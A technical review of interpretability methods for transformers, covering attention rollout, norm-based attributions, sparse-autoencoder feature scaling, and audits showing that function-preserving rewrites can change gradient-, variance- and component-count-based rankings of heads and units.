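The weights in a late layer don't refer to individual inputs, because by then each token's vector already contains information from other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input:

1. In each layer, average the attention weights over the heads. This gives a matrix W with a row for each receiving token and a column for each token it draws on.
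2. Average W with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection: A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I.
3. Multiply the matrices A of all the layers, with the last layer on the left.

This invented example has two layers and two tokens, one for pressure and one for creatinine. Each cell lists the weight on pressure, then the weight on creatinine.

| Receiving token | W, layer 1 | A, layer 1 | W, layer 2 | A, layer 2 | Rollout |
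|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| Creatinine | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.24, 0.76 |

The 0.48 in the first row is the sum of two routes from creatinine to the final pressure token. Creatinine can enter the pressure token in layer 1 and stay there (0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12), or stay in its own token in layer 1 and enter the pressure token in layer 2 (0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36).

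If the model predicts from one special token, the analyst uses that token's row as the scores. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, study a model that averages all the final tokens, so they add up each column instead. In the example, the columns sum to 0.76 for pressure and 1.24 for creatinine, or 38% and 62% of the total.

### Why the inputs' units have no effect

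FT-Transformer, a common transformer for tabular data, has one token per feature. For a numeric feature, it multiplies the value x by a learned vector w and adds a learned vector b. If the feature's unit and zero point change, w and b can be adjusted to compensate, just as the weights and biases of an ordinary first layer can. The token is then the same vector as before, so the queries, keys and attention weights stay the same.

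Taking the logarithm of a feature also leaves the token unchanged, provided that the compensated model inverts the logarithm first. Rollout therefore stays the same under every compensated recoding of a single feature, including those that change IG's attributions. It also has no baseline to convert.

Some researchers interpret attention weights as feature importance. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) reports that FT-Transformer's creators averaged the model's attention weights over rows, layers and heads. They found that, on a few datasets, these averages performed similarly to integrated gradients (IG) in a test based on rank correlation.

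### Rollout is invariant to too much

Rollout also stays the same when it should be able to change. Suppose we double every value vector in the last layer without adjusting anything else. Each token now receives twice as much from the attention heads, so the predictions generally change, but the attention weights do not. We could even set these value vectors to zero. Layer 2 in the example would then mix nothing, yet rollout would still give creatinine 48% of the final pressure token. (In an earlier layer, the same edit could change rollout indirectly, because later queries and keys depend on that layer's output.)

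Rollout doesn't use the model's output either, so it gives the same scores for every class. A feature gets the same score for the probability of repayment as for the probability of default, so rollout can't show whether the feature raised or lowered a prediction.

Attention weights don't reflect the lengths of the value vectors they multiply. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. These two weights could not occur together, since a token's weights add up to 1, but weights of 0.1 and 0.9 could. The contributions would then have lengths of 2 and 0.9, and rollout would rank the two tokens in the wrong order.

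The factor of 0.5 for the residual connection is a convention, not a measured value. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, gives the example of two tokens that each attend only to the other. Averaging the attention matrix with the identity puts 0.5 in every cell, so rollout treats the two tokens as completely mixed. If the residual connection had a weight of 0.8, each row would keep 0.8 for its own token, and the two tokens would remain easy to tell apart.

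Rola also found a misleading result of this kind in a trained network, the image model DINOv2-L. The Dobrushin coefficient measures how much the rows of a rollout matrix differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most different rows, which is 0.28 in the example above. For DINOv2-L, which has 24 layers, it averaged 0.0022 over 512 images. A value this low would mean that every image patch ends up with nearly the same representation, but the model's patch representations work well for labelling individual pixels and estimating depth, which would be impossible if they were interchangeable. Rola infers that they differ from the model's published performance rather than from the patch vectors themselves, but the inference is hard to avoid. Something that rollout omits must keep the patches distinct, such as the value vectors, the feed-forward networks, the normalisation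 or the true strength of the residual connection.

### Adding the lengths of the vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replaced the attention weight with the length of what a token actually contributes:

‖αᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ)‖, where f(x) = (x·W_V + b_V)·W_O

Here W_V and b_V produce the value vector, W_O is the output projection, and the double bars stand for length. They applied this to BERT, a language model from 2018, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT puts very large attention weights on [SEP], a token that only marks the end of a passage. But the vectors f(x) for [SEP] are short, so its contributions are generally small. This explains an earlier finding that changing the weights on [SEP] hardly affects BERT's predictions.

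The weights and lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69 for [SEP], but only −0.06 for tokens other than special tokens, commas and full stops. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean. Attention weights can vary far more, so they may still rank ordinary words reasonably well.

The next step was to measure the residual connection instead of assuming that it counts for half. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the output of the attention block into a vector that comes from the token itself and a vector that comes from all the other tokens. The mixing ratio is the length of the second vector divided by the sum of the two lengths. It depends strongly on what the calculation includes:

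| What the calculation includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and rollout's fixed half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weighted vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weighted vectors and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Weighted vectors, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The residual connection therefore carries much more than the half that rollout assumes, and the error compounds over layers. If we treat the averages as shares, about 8% of a token would pass through BERT's 12 layers without mixing, compared with 0.03% under rollout's assumption. The mixing ratio also varies between models, from 37% in a very small BERT to 15% in a large one, so no single number could replace 0.5 for all of them.

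*GlobEnc*, by Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), adds the normalisation at the end of each layer and then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does. It still leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network, whose nonlinear function makes it impossible to split the output exactly among the tokens. Modarressi and colleagues compared several versions with gradient-based scores for three BERT classifiers, which judged the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). The table gives the average rank correlations:

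| Layer scores combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

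Replacing the fixed half with a measured ratio and replacing attention weights with vector norms both improve the agreement. But including more of the network doesn't always help, since adding the first normalisation without the second removes almost all of the agreement.

The correlations measure agreement with another attribution method, not with the effect of removing a word. The gradient-based score is the length of gradient × input, computed on the word vectors. Its implicit baseline is therefore the zero vector, which may not correspond to any word.

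### Which lengths are well defined

A vector's length is a reliable measure of contribution only if equivalent networks give the same length. Suppose we multiply a head's value vectors by 10 and divide its output projection by 10. These changes cancel, so the head adds the same vector to the residual stream and every prediction stays the same. The value vectors are now ten times longer before the output projection, but their length after it hasn't changed. Kobayashi and colleagues measure length after the projection, so this rescaling doesn't affect their scores.

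The factor can differ between directions. Suppose a head's output before the projection is (3, 0) for one text and (0, 2) for another. We can multiply the second coordinate by 10 and divide the matching row of the output projection by 10. The lengths change from 3 and 2 to 3 and 20, which reverses their order, but the vectors after the projection stay the same. More generally, we can apply any invertible matrix to the value vectors and cancel it by applying its inverse in the output projection.

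Lengths after the projection, ‖αᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ)‖, can still depend on an arbitrary zero point, as gradient × input does. Attention weights add up to 1, so adding the same vector u to every value vector adds u·W_O to the head's output. In BERT, the bias after the projection can cancel this addition. Suppose two tokens have projected vectors that lie along one line, at 1 and 3. Shifting both by −3 moves them to −2 and 0, so the token that had the longer vector now has a length of zero, although every prediction is the same. Measuring each vector from the average value vector would remove this dependence. Models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 have no biases in their attention layers, so they have no bias to cancel the shift.

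### Scoring heads before the projection

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, use a length before the projection to look for parts of language models that respond to stories. They cite Kobayashi and colleagues as the reason for using lengths, but define a head's score for a text with L tokens as

a = (‖head₁‖ + … + ‖head_L‖) / L

where each headₜ is the head's output for token t before the output projection. They then compute the rank correlation between this score and how story-like the texts are, and select the heads with a correlation of at least 0.5.

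Multiplying a head's value vectors by 10 multiplies its score by 10 for every text. This doesn't change the order of the texts, so the correlation stays the same. Comparing two heads' raw scores would be meaningless, but Liu and colleagues compare correlations.

Rescaling some directions more than others can change which texts score highest, as the example with lengths of 3 and 2 shows. Equivalent networks could therefore have different sets of "narrative heads". Such rescaling is still possible in Llama and Gemma, where several heads share the same value vectors, but it has to adjust the output projections of all those heads. Measuring the length after the projection would remove this ambiguity with little extra computation.

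Liu and colleagues also tested the selected heads by setting their outputs to zero. Rescaling can't affect this test, because zero stays zero. For 394 texts rated by people, they measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token, and then correlated this loss with the story ratings:

| Model | Heads removed | Correlation | 95% interval | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.06 |
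| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.22 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 | −0.06 |

The effect is absent in GPT-2 and modest in the other two models. Removing neurons selected by a similar correlation gave 0.65 to 0.84. The result for heads might be weaker because of the choice of length or because heads matter less for this task, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also tests each set of heads together, so it doesn't show that any single head in the set matters.

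### The scale of the residual stream

Lengths after the output projection are lengths in the residual stream, and the stream's own scale can differ between equivalent networks. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, gives the argument for models that normalise the stream before each block reads it:

o_ℓ = o_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(norm(o_{ℓ−1}))

Here o_ℓ is a token's vector after block ℓ, and F_ℓ is the block's computation. Normalisation removes the overall scale of its input, so norm(2·o) = norm(o). To double the stream from block 20 onwards, we multiply the whole output of block 20, including the residual part, by 2 and double what every later block adds. Each block still receives the same normalised vector, and the final normalisation removes the factor of 2 before the model computes its output.

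When Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B, no output score changed by more than 0.000014, which is rounding error. Mazaheri wanted to rule out one measure, the size of the average derivative of the final stream with respect to an earlier one. That measure doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20, as the algebra predicts.

Unlike a standard transformer, the rewritten network needs a multiplier on the residual connection. Mazaheri claims only that it computes the same function as the original. However, multiplying the stream by the same factor in every layer requires no new part, since we can scale the initial token vectors and everything the blocks add. Absolute lengths are therefore arbitrary even within the standard architecture.

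We can scale BERT's hidden vectors by a different factor in each layer without adding any components, because BERT normalises after each residual addition and the normalisation has learned multipliers. For example, we can double the multipliers and biases of the normalisation that ends one layer, halve the weights that produce the next layer's queries, keys and values, and double that layer's output projection and its bias. The next normalisation then removes the factor of 2, except for a negligible effect from the small constant that prevents division by zero.

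This affects some of the results for BERT. The correlation of −0.69 for [SEP] uses lengths from all layers, so an equivalent BERT with different layer scales could give another value. The same applies to the correlation of 0.75 that Kobayashi and colleagues found between a word's rarity and the length of its vector averaged over all heads. Their comparison of [SEP] with other tokens inside each layer doesn't depend on these scales. Neither does the mixing ratio, because a layer's scale factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In GlobEnc, rescaling a layer multiplies all the final scores by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

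Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, use a ratio that also takes direction into account. If v̂ⱼ is token j's projected value vector and oᵢ is the attention layer's output for token i, the contribution of token j through one head is

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ · (‖v̂ⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) · cos(oᵢ, v̂ⱼ)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The layer's scale cancels in the ratio of lengths, and the contributions sum to 1 over all heads and tokens. Suppose the layer has one head, with weights of 0.9 on a vector of length 1 and 0.1 on a vector of length 20 that points the opposite way. The output has length 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, so the contributions are −0.82 and 1.82. Like the shares of a prediction, the contributions become very large in magnitude when the vectors nearly cancel.

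### Tests against ablation

Ablation, which means removing part of an input or network and measuring the effect, can check attributions without relying on another attribution method. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a sentence needs a singular or plural verb. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout, 0.69 for the first layer's attention weights and 0.29 for the last layer's. Rollout's advantage therefore depends on which layer it is compared with.

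Newer tests on images give conflicting results. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) deleted the highest-ranked parts of an image first and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated. Lower scores are better. On a small vision transformer, rollout scored 0.211 and last-layer attention scored 0.367. In a separate comparison, Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, did no better than a random order. On MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured objects, rollout again beat last-layer attention, but RISE, which masks random parts of the image, beat both.

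*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) found the opposite order for rollout and last-layer attention when it used the scores to choose which image patches to send to a server for classification. Patches chosen by rollout gave lower accuracy than patches chosen by last-layer attention, unless only a small fraction was sent. The paper attributes this to noise from the early layers, which rollout accumulates. Multiplying the attention matrices from only a selected range of layers worked better than either method. The disagreement may be partly explained by the difference between keeping the best patches and deleting them. Neither result supports using rollout over all layers as a default.

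*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) tests a successor called TokenRank, which treats a head's attention matrix as the probabilities of moving between tokens and ranks each token by its long-run share of visits. Removing the top-ranked tokens from the attention matrices reduced the accuracy of several vision transformers more than the alternative rankings did. The researchers kept the special tokens because removing them caused a very large drop in accuracy.

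Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared measures within layers on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the projected value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how well the model still predicted text. Attention weights gave the worst rankings. Multiplying them by the vectors' lengths improved the rankings, and contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate. This test favours contribution weights more than deleting words from the input would, because it removes the vectors from which they are calculated. The main comparison also left out tokens that attract a lot of attention but carry little meaning, the kind on which weights and lengths disagreed most in BERT.

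The evidence is weaker for tabular data. Biccari and colleagues applied rollout to transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and other measurements. Rollout's ranking of the variables agreed with approximate SHAP values on some of the top variables, but only weakly over the full list. They describe rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads information, not as a faithful attribution. Their experiments compare rankings without removing any variables, so the results do not show which ranking better reflects what the model uses.

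## Audits of trained models: rewriting the internals without changing the function

A function-preserving rewrite changes a network's weights but leaves its output the same for every input, as a compensated change in a feature's unit does. One example is doubling the residual stream, and another is multiplying an attention head's value vectors by 10 while dividing its output projection by 10. If the score for a neuron or an attention head changes under such a rewrite, the score depends on more than what the network computes.

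In 2026 several researchers used such rewrites to audit trained models. They rewrote a model, confirmed that its predictions had stayed the same, recomputed the scores and checked whether the same neurons, heads or components still ranked highest.

### Two rewrites, step by step

Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights w, bias b and activation a = max(0, w·x + b). It passes v·a to the next layer, where v is an outgoing weight. If we multiply w and b by a positive number s, the activation becomes

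a' = max(0, s·(w·x + b)) = s·a

Dividing v by s then gives (v/s)·(s·a) = v·a, so the next layer receives the same number as before. For example, a unit with an activation of 5 and an outgoing weight of 0.4 contributes 2. With s = 10, the activation becomes 50, the weight becomes 0.04 and the contribution is still 2.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such rewrites. We can scale a hidden unit's input by a positive number and compensate in its outgoing weights if the activation function's output is then multiplied by a fixed power of that number. Tanh lacks this property, and the only scaling it allows is a flip of sign. In Llama-style models, each hidden channel multiplies a gate by a second value, which we can scale by any nonzero number if we divide the channel's outgoing weights by the same number.

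The other rewrite concerns attention, where a head compares a query q with a key k by taking their product. If we multiply the query matrix (and its bias) by c and the key matrix by 1/c, then

(c·q) · (k/c) = q · k

The attention weights therefore stay the same. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the query matrix shrinks by a factor of c, and the gradient with respect to the key matrix grows by the same factor.

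More generally, we can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and cancel it in the keys. Many current models allow fewer rewrites because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) works out that this leaves only a rotation and a positive scaling within each pair, so we can still multiply all the queries by c and divide the keys by c.

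| Score | ReLU unit scaled by s | Queries scaled by c, keys by 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the activation | × s | Queries × c, keys ÷ c |
| Variance of the activation | × s² | Queries × c², keys ÷ c² |
| Gradient for the activation | ÷ s | Queries ÷ c, keys × c |
| Gradient for the weights | Incoming ÷ s, outgoing × s | Query matrix ÷ c, key matrix × c |
| Activation × its gradient | Same | Same |
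| Weight × its gradient | Same | Same |
| Effect of setting the unit or head to zero | Same | Same |
| Input gradients, IG, Shapley values | Same | Same |

Multiplying an activation a by s divides its gradient g by s, so activation × gradient stays the same: (s·a)(g/s) = a·g. Gradient × input is unaffected by a change of units for the same reason. Both methods still depend on where zero is. So does the effect of setting a head's output to zero, because BERT's biases let us move a constant out of the head without changing the function. Replacing the head's output with its average avoids this dependence.

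### An audit of attention heads

*Same Function, Different Gradients*, by Bum Jun Kim, tests scores based on the gradient with respect to a model's weights. Such scores can be used for pruning, which removes the parts of a network that seem to matter least.

Each audit covers one layer and one pair of matrices, either query and key or value and output projection. In the main audits, Kim scaled the 12 heads of a layer by factors from 0.125 to 10 and ranked the heads by the length of their gradients before and after scaling. These 66 audits cover DistilBERT, BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on four language-understanding tasks. No predictions changed, but the median overlap between the top three heads before and after scaling was 1/3. Two random choices of three heads out of 12 would overlap by 1/4 on average.

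The results were similar for an image model and for models that generate text:

| Models | Audits | Median top-3 overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language classifiers | 66 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| ViT image classifier | 24 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2-medium | 48 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2-large | 72 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 44 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Predictions stayed the same throughout, apart from a single next-token prediction that rounding changed in one GPT-2-large audit.

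The rewrites also affect a method for training on private data, which shortens each example's gradient if it exceeds a length limit. In the 66 audits, a median of 20.8% of examples had gradients that crossed the limit after the rewrite.

To test whether the changed rankings matter, Kim ranked all of a model's heads in one list and removed the lowest 15%. The difference was largest for an ELECTRA model that judges the sentiment of film reviews with 95.18% accuracy. Using the original model's ranking, the rule removed 22 of 144 heads, and accuracy fell to 50.92%. Using the rewritten model's ranking, it removed 18 of those heads and four others, and accuracy was 94.84%. The first set included every head in the last layer, while the second left two of them in place. A DistilBERT model that had not yet learned the task also scored 50.92%, so the pruned ELECTRA probably gave every review the same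 label.

This was the most extreme of 14 such comparisons, with factors of up to 10. Factors between 0.5 and 2 had smaller but still visible effects. In 324 audits of DistilBERT, the average top-3 overlap was 0.79 with these mild factors and 0.51 with the large ones. After mild scaling of RoBERTa's value and output matrices, the pruned models differed in accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on a paraphrase task, but by less than half a point on film reviews. A changed ranking may therefore do no harm if the model doesn't need the heads on either list.

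As a control, Kim compared gradients with respect to the pixels of 32 images before and after rewriting the image classifier. Their cosine similarity was at least 0.99998, as expected, because these gradients depend only on the function the classifier computes.

The audit doesn't apply to every gradient-based pruning method. Kim notes that one well-known method for pruning heads uses the derivative with respect to a switch that turns the head on or off. Another, for pruning channels, uses activation × gradient. AdaLoRA, which decides how much capacity to give each part of a fine-tuned model, uses products of weights and their gradients. A simple rescaling cancels out in all three measures.

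### Any ranking is possible

Suppose a head's gradient has length 3 for the query matrix and 4 for the key matrix, so its combined score is √(3² + 4²) = 5. After we multiply the queries by c and the keys by 1/c, the score S satisfies

S² = 9/c² + 16·c²

The smallest possible score is 4.9, at c = 0.87, and the score has no upper limit. Another head has lengths of 1 and 2 and a score of 2.2. Setting c = 3 raises its score to √(1/9 + 36), or 6.0, which is higher than the first head's score.

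Kim proves that such rescaling can produce any ranking of any number of heads, provided that none of the gradients is zero. The proof has three steps:

1. Find each head's smallest possible score, and take a number above all of them.
2. Assign each head a target above that number, in whatever order we want.
3. Choose each head's c so that its score equals the target.

Each head has its own factor c, so adjusting one doesn't affect the others. In one layer of DistilBERT, Kim reversed the ranking of all 12 heads with factors between 0.16 and 4.5, without changing any prediction.

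Rewrites that mix coordinates can make even the effect of removing a component ambiguous. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models, adds the product B·A of two narrow matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Each column of B and the matching row of A form one component, and some compression tools drop the components that seem least useful. But B·G and G⁻¹·A have the same product for any invertible matrix G, so the same update can be split into different components.

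Suppose B and A are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Dropping the first component changes the product BA by a matrix of length 1. If G has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product the same, but the first component becomes a matrix with rows (1, −10) and (0, 0). Dropping it now changes the product by a length of about 10, because the second component had been cancelling the −10. Kim proves that, depending on G, dropping a given component can change the product by any amount at or above the product's smallest nonzero singular value.

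In six trained LoRA adapters, rescaling alone changed many of the components that a gradient score marked for removal. The median accuracy difference was only 0.34 percentage points on one task and zero on the other, so here, too, most of the disagreement was over components that had little effect on accuracy.

### Scores that survive a rewrite

Kim tests three replacements for the raw gradient:

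- **Removing each head** and measuring how much the output changes. This takes one extra run of the model per head.
- **Multiplying lengths**, the length of each weight matrix by the length of its gradient. The factors c and 1/c cancel.
- **Balancing**, which means rescaling each pair of matrices to equal length before computing gradients.

All three chose the same top heads before and after rewriting in all 66 audits. Balancing leads us to remove the same heads from two equivalent models, but removing them may still ruin both. Balancing is also a convention, like dividing a feature by its standard deviation. We could instead rescale each pair until its two gradients have equal length. This would also give equivalent models the same ranking, but that ranking might differ from the one balancing gives.

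None of the cheap remedies covers rewrites by a general matrix G. For those, Kim uses the gradient Z with respect to the product B·A, restricted to changes that keep the product's rank:

score = ‖P·Z + Z·Q − P·Z·Q‖

Here P projects onto the columns of B and Q onto the rows of A. P, Q and Z don't change when G mixes the components. The result is one number for the whole product, so it can't be used to rank the components.

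Another approach is to build a score only from products that the rewrites don't change. Bento does this with the combined query–key matrix. It measures how much a head's token scores can vary with position, compared with the part that doesn't depend on position. Across four models, this measure had rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74 with how strongly heads act as induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time.

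The measure is invariant to rewrites inside the head, but not to every rewrite that preserves the function. Many models multiply each coordinate of a normalised vector by a learned gain before the vector reaches the head. We can fold these gains into the query and key matrices without changing the function, but this scales some entries of the combined matrix more than others, which changes the measure. Anyone claiming invariance therefore has to specify which rewrites the claim covers.

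### Pruning by variance

Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least and replaces each with its average, which it adds to the next layer's biases. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, compares two scores for a unit with activation a and outgoing weights W:

variance score = Var(a)

output score = Var(a) · ‖W‖²

Scaling a ReLU unit by s multiplies its variance by s² and divides ‖W‖² by s². According to Asiaee's proposition, the output score therefore stays the same, but scaling each unit by its own factor can rearrange the variances almost arbitrarily.

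For example, suppose unit A has a variance of 4 and a squared outgoing length of 0.01, and unit B has a variance of 1 and a squared outgoing length of 0.25. The variance score keeps A, while the output score keeps B, which scores 0.25 to A's 0.04. If we scale B by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3, its variance becomes 9 and the variance score keeps B instead, but the output scores don't change.

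Asiaee tested this on the last hidden layer of two image classifiers, scaling each unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and keeping half the units. The table shows the overlap between the units kept before and after, measured as the number on both lists divided by the number on either:

| Network | Output score | Variance score | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
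| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

With such extreme factors, pruning by variance keeps barely more of the same units than random pruning would. Without rescaling, the output score and the variance score performed almost equally. One test copied internal activations from one image to another and checked whether the pruned and original networks still chose the same class. On the small network, with three quarters of the units kept, they agreed 85.8% of the time for the output score and 85.0% for the variance score. After a small vision transformer was pruned and fine-tuned, its accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the original for every method, including random pruning.

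The proposition covers rescaling the units being scored, but not the units they feed into. That is enough for the last hidden layer, whose outgoing weights lead to class scores that share a unit of measurement. In an earlier layer, the outgoing weights lead to other ReLU units, whose scales are also arbitrary. Scaling one of those ReLU units by 10 multiplies one term of ‖W‖² by 100 for every unit in the layer below, which can change the ranking of the units in that lower layer. For earlier layers, the output score would therefore need to replace ‖W‖² with the effect on the final output.

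### Counting components after a rotation

Some analyses ask how many directions in a model's hidden vectors carry structure. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, examines one common way to count them, parallel analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each token and a column for each hidden coordinate:

1. Find the principal components, the directions in which the rows vary most, and the variance along each.
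2. Shuffle every column separately. This keeps each column's values but breaks the correlations between columns.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times and record how much variance the components of the shuffled tables have.
4. Starting with the largest, keep each real component that exceeds the 95th percentile of its shuffled counterparts, and stop at the first failure.

The rewrite rotates the residual stream and cancels the rotation in the matrices that read from and write to the stream. The rotation doesn't change the variances of the real components, but it does change the columns that are shuffled.

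Suppose all the tokens lie on a line, with a variance of 1 along it. If the line is the first coordinate axis, shuffling that column only reorders the tokens, so the shuffled variance is also 1. The real component doesn't exceed it, so the count is 0. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, two columns each have a variance of 0.5. Shuffling breaks their correlation, and with many tokens the largest shuffled variance is only slightly above 0.5. The real component still has a variance of 1, so the count is 1.

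A different way of shuffling won't solve this. Karasan proves that if a procedure uses only the table, keeps the values in every column and gives matching results after any rotation, it can only reorder whole rows. Reordering rows leaves the correlations intact, so it provides no baseline for the real components. A procedure can avoid the problem by not preserving the exact column values, for instance by drawing random vectors with the same total variance in all directions.

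Karasan's audit uses the component count in a score for whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. It covers five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, three question-answering datasets and five rotations of each model. Over the 75 combinations, the rotation changed the count for a median of 79% of texts and the yes-or-no decision for 26%. The median change in the count was 2, from a typical value of 39.

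Shuffling is random, so a count can also change between two runs on the same model. Karasan measured this for the four models that allow any rotation. The table gives medians over 12 combinations of model and dataset:

| Share of texts with a different result | After a rotation | With a new random seed |
|---|---|---|
| Component count | 76% | 6% |
| Decision | 29% | 0% |

The new seed changed none of the 1,200 decisions, though it did change 74 of the 1,200 component counts.

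A separate test skipped the scoring step that divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. That step can change the variances of the real components after a rotation, so without it, any effect beyond rounding must come from the shuffled tables. One rotation changed the component count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. The fair comparison is with the 74 counts that changed under a new seed, not with the figures for decisions.

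The decision rates may overstate the practical harm, because Karasan kept the original model's decision threshold for the rotated models, whereas someone working with a rotated model would normally set a new one. But a new threshold would not correct the order of the scores, and for a median of 10% of questions, the rotation reversed which text scored higher, the one with the evidence or the one without.

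Two alternative scores use only dot products between token vectors, which a rotation does not change. Rotation changed these scores by less than 0.0000001, and they separated texts with the evidence from texts without it about as well as the original score did. The median chance of correctly ranking a random text with the evidence against a random text without it was 0.70 and 0.71 for the two alternatives, and 0.70 for the original.

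### The scale of sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers often prefer to interpret features learned from hidden activations instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and writes each activation vector h approximately as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … + z_m·d_m

The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, and zᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. An encoder computes each zᵢ from h, usually with a ReLU.

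A dictionary feature is therefore a ReLU unit, and its scale is arbitrary for the same reason. If D is the matrix of directions, then

D·z = (c·D)·(z/c)

An activation of 8 on a direction of length 0.5 makes the same contribution as an activation of 4 on the same direction rescaled to length 1. Whether one feature is more active than another therefore depends on the lengths chosen for their directions.

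Training has to deal with the same freedom. A simple loss adds the squared reconstruction error to λ times the sum of the activations, where λ sets how strongly the training favours sparsity. The training could make this penalty as small as it liked by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, describe two remedies. One resets every direction to length 1 after each training step. The other multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction:

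penalty = λ · (z₁·‖d₁‖ + … + z_m·‖d_m‖)

The product zᵢ·‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's contribution to h, so rescaling doesn't change it. With this penalty, the directions can have any length, so the raw activations of two features are not comparable until we multiply each by its direction's length.

Brzozowski and Chung also propose a quality score for features, the inner product of the encoder's weights for a feature with its decoder direction. Features with low scores tend to be ones that a second dictionary doesn't rediscover. Both the score and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors stay the same when we multiply the encoder weights by c and divide the direction by c. If we stretch one coordinate of h and adjust the encoder and decoder to match, the score still stays the same, but the cosine generally changes.

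Their training method forces this inner product to equal 1 for every feature. This constraint doesn't determine a feature's scale, because multiplying the encoder weights e by c and dividing d by c leaves the product at 1. The method also reduces the share of features that never activate, from about 20% in a standard dictionary of 4,096 features to nearly zero.

### Equal strengths, unequal pushes

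A common experiment changes a feature's activation and observes what the model does. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write the edited activation as

h' = h + D·(z' − z)

where z' holds the new feature activations. This keeps whatever part of h the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If we replaced h with the decoded b + D·z' instead, the result would mix the effect of the edit with that of the reconstruction error.

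Setting a feature to zero or doubling its activation gives the same h' whatever the feature's scale, but the effect of adding 5 to the activation depends on the scale. Adding 5 moves h by a length of 5 if the feature's direction in the dictionary has unit length, but by only 2 if the direction has length 0.4. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore advise recording how a dictionary normalises its decoder when comparing methods.

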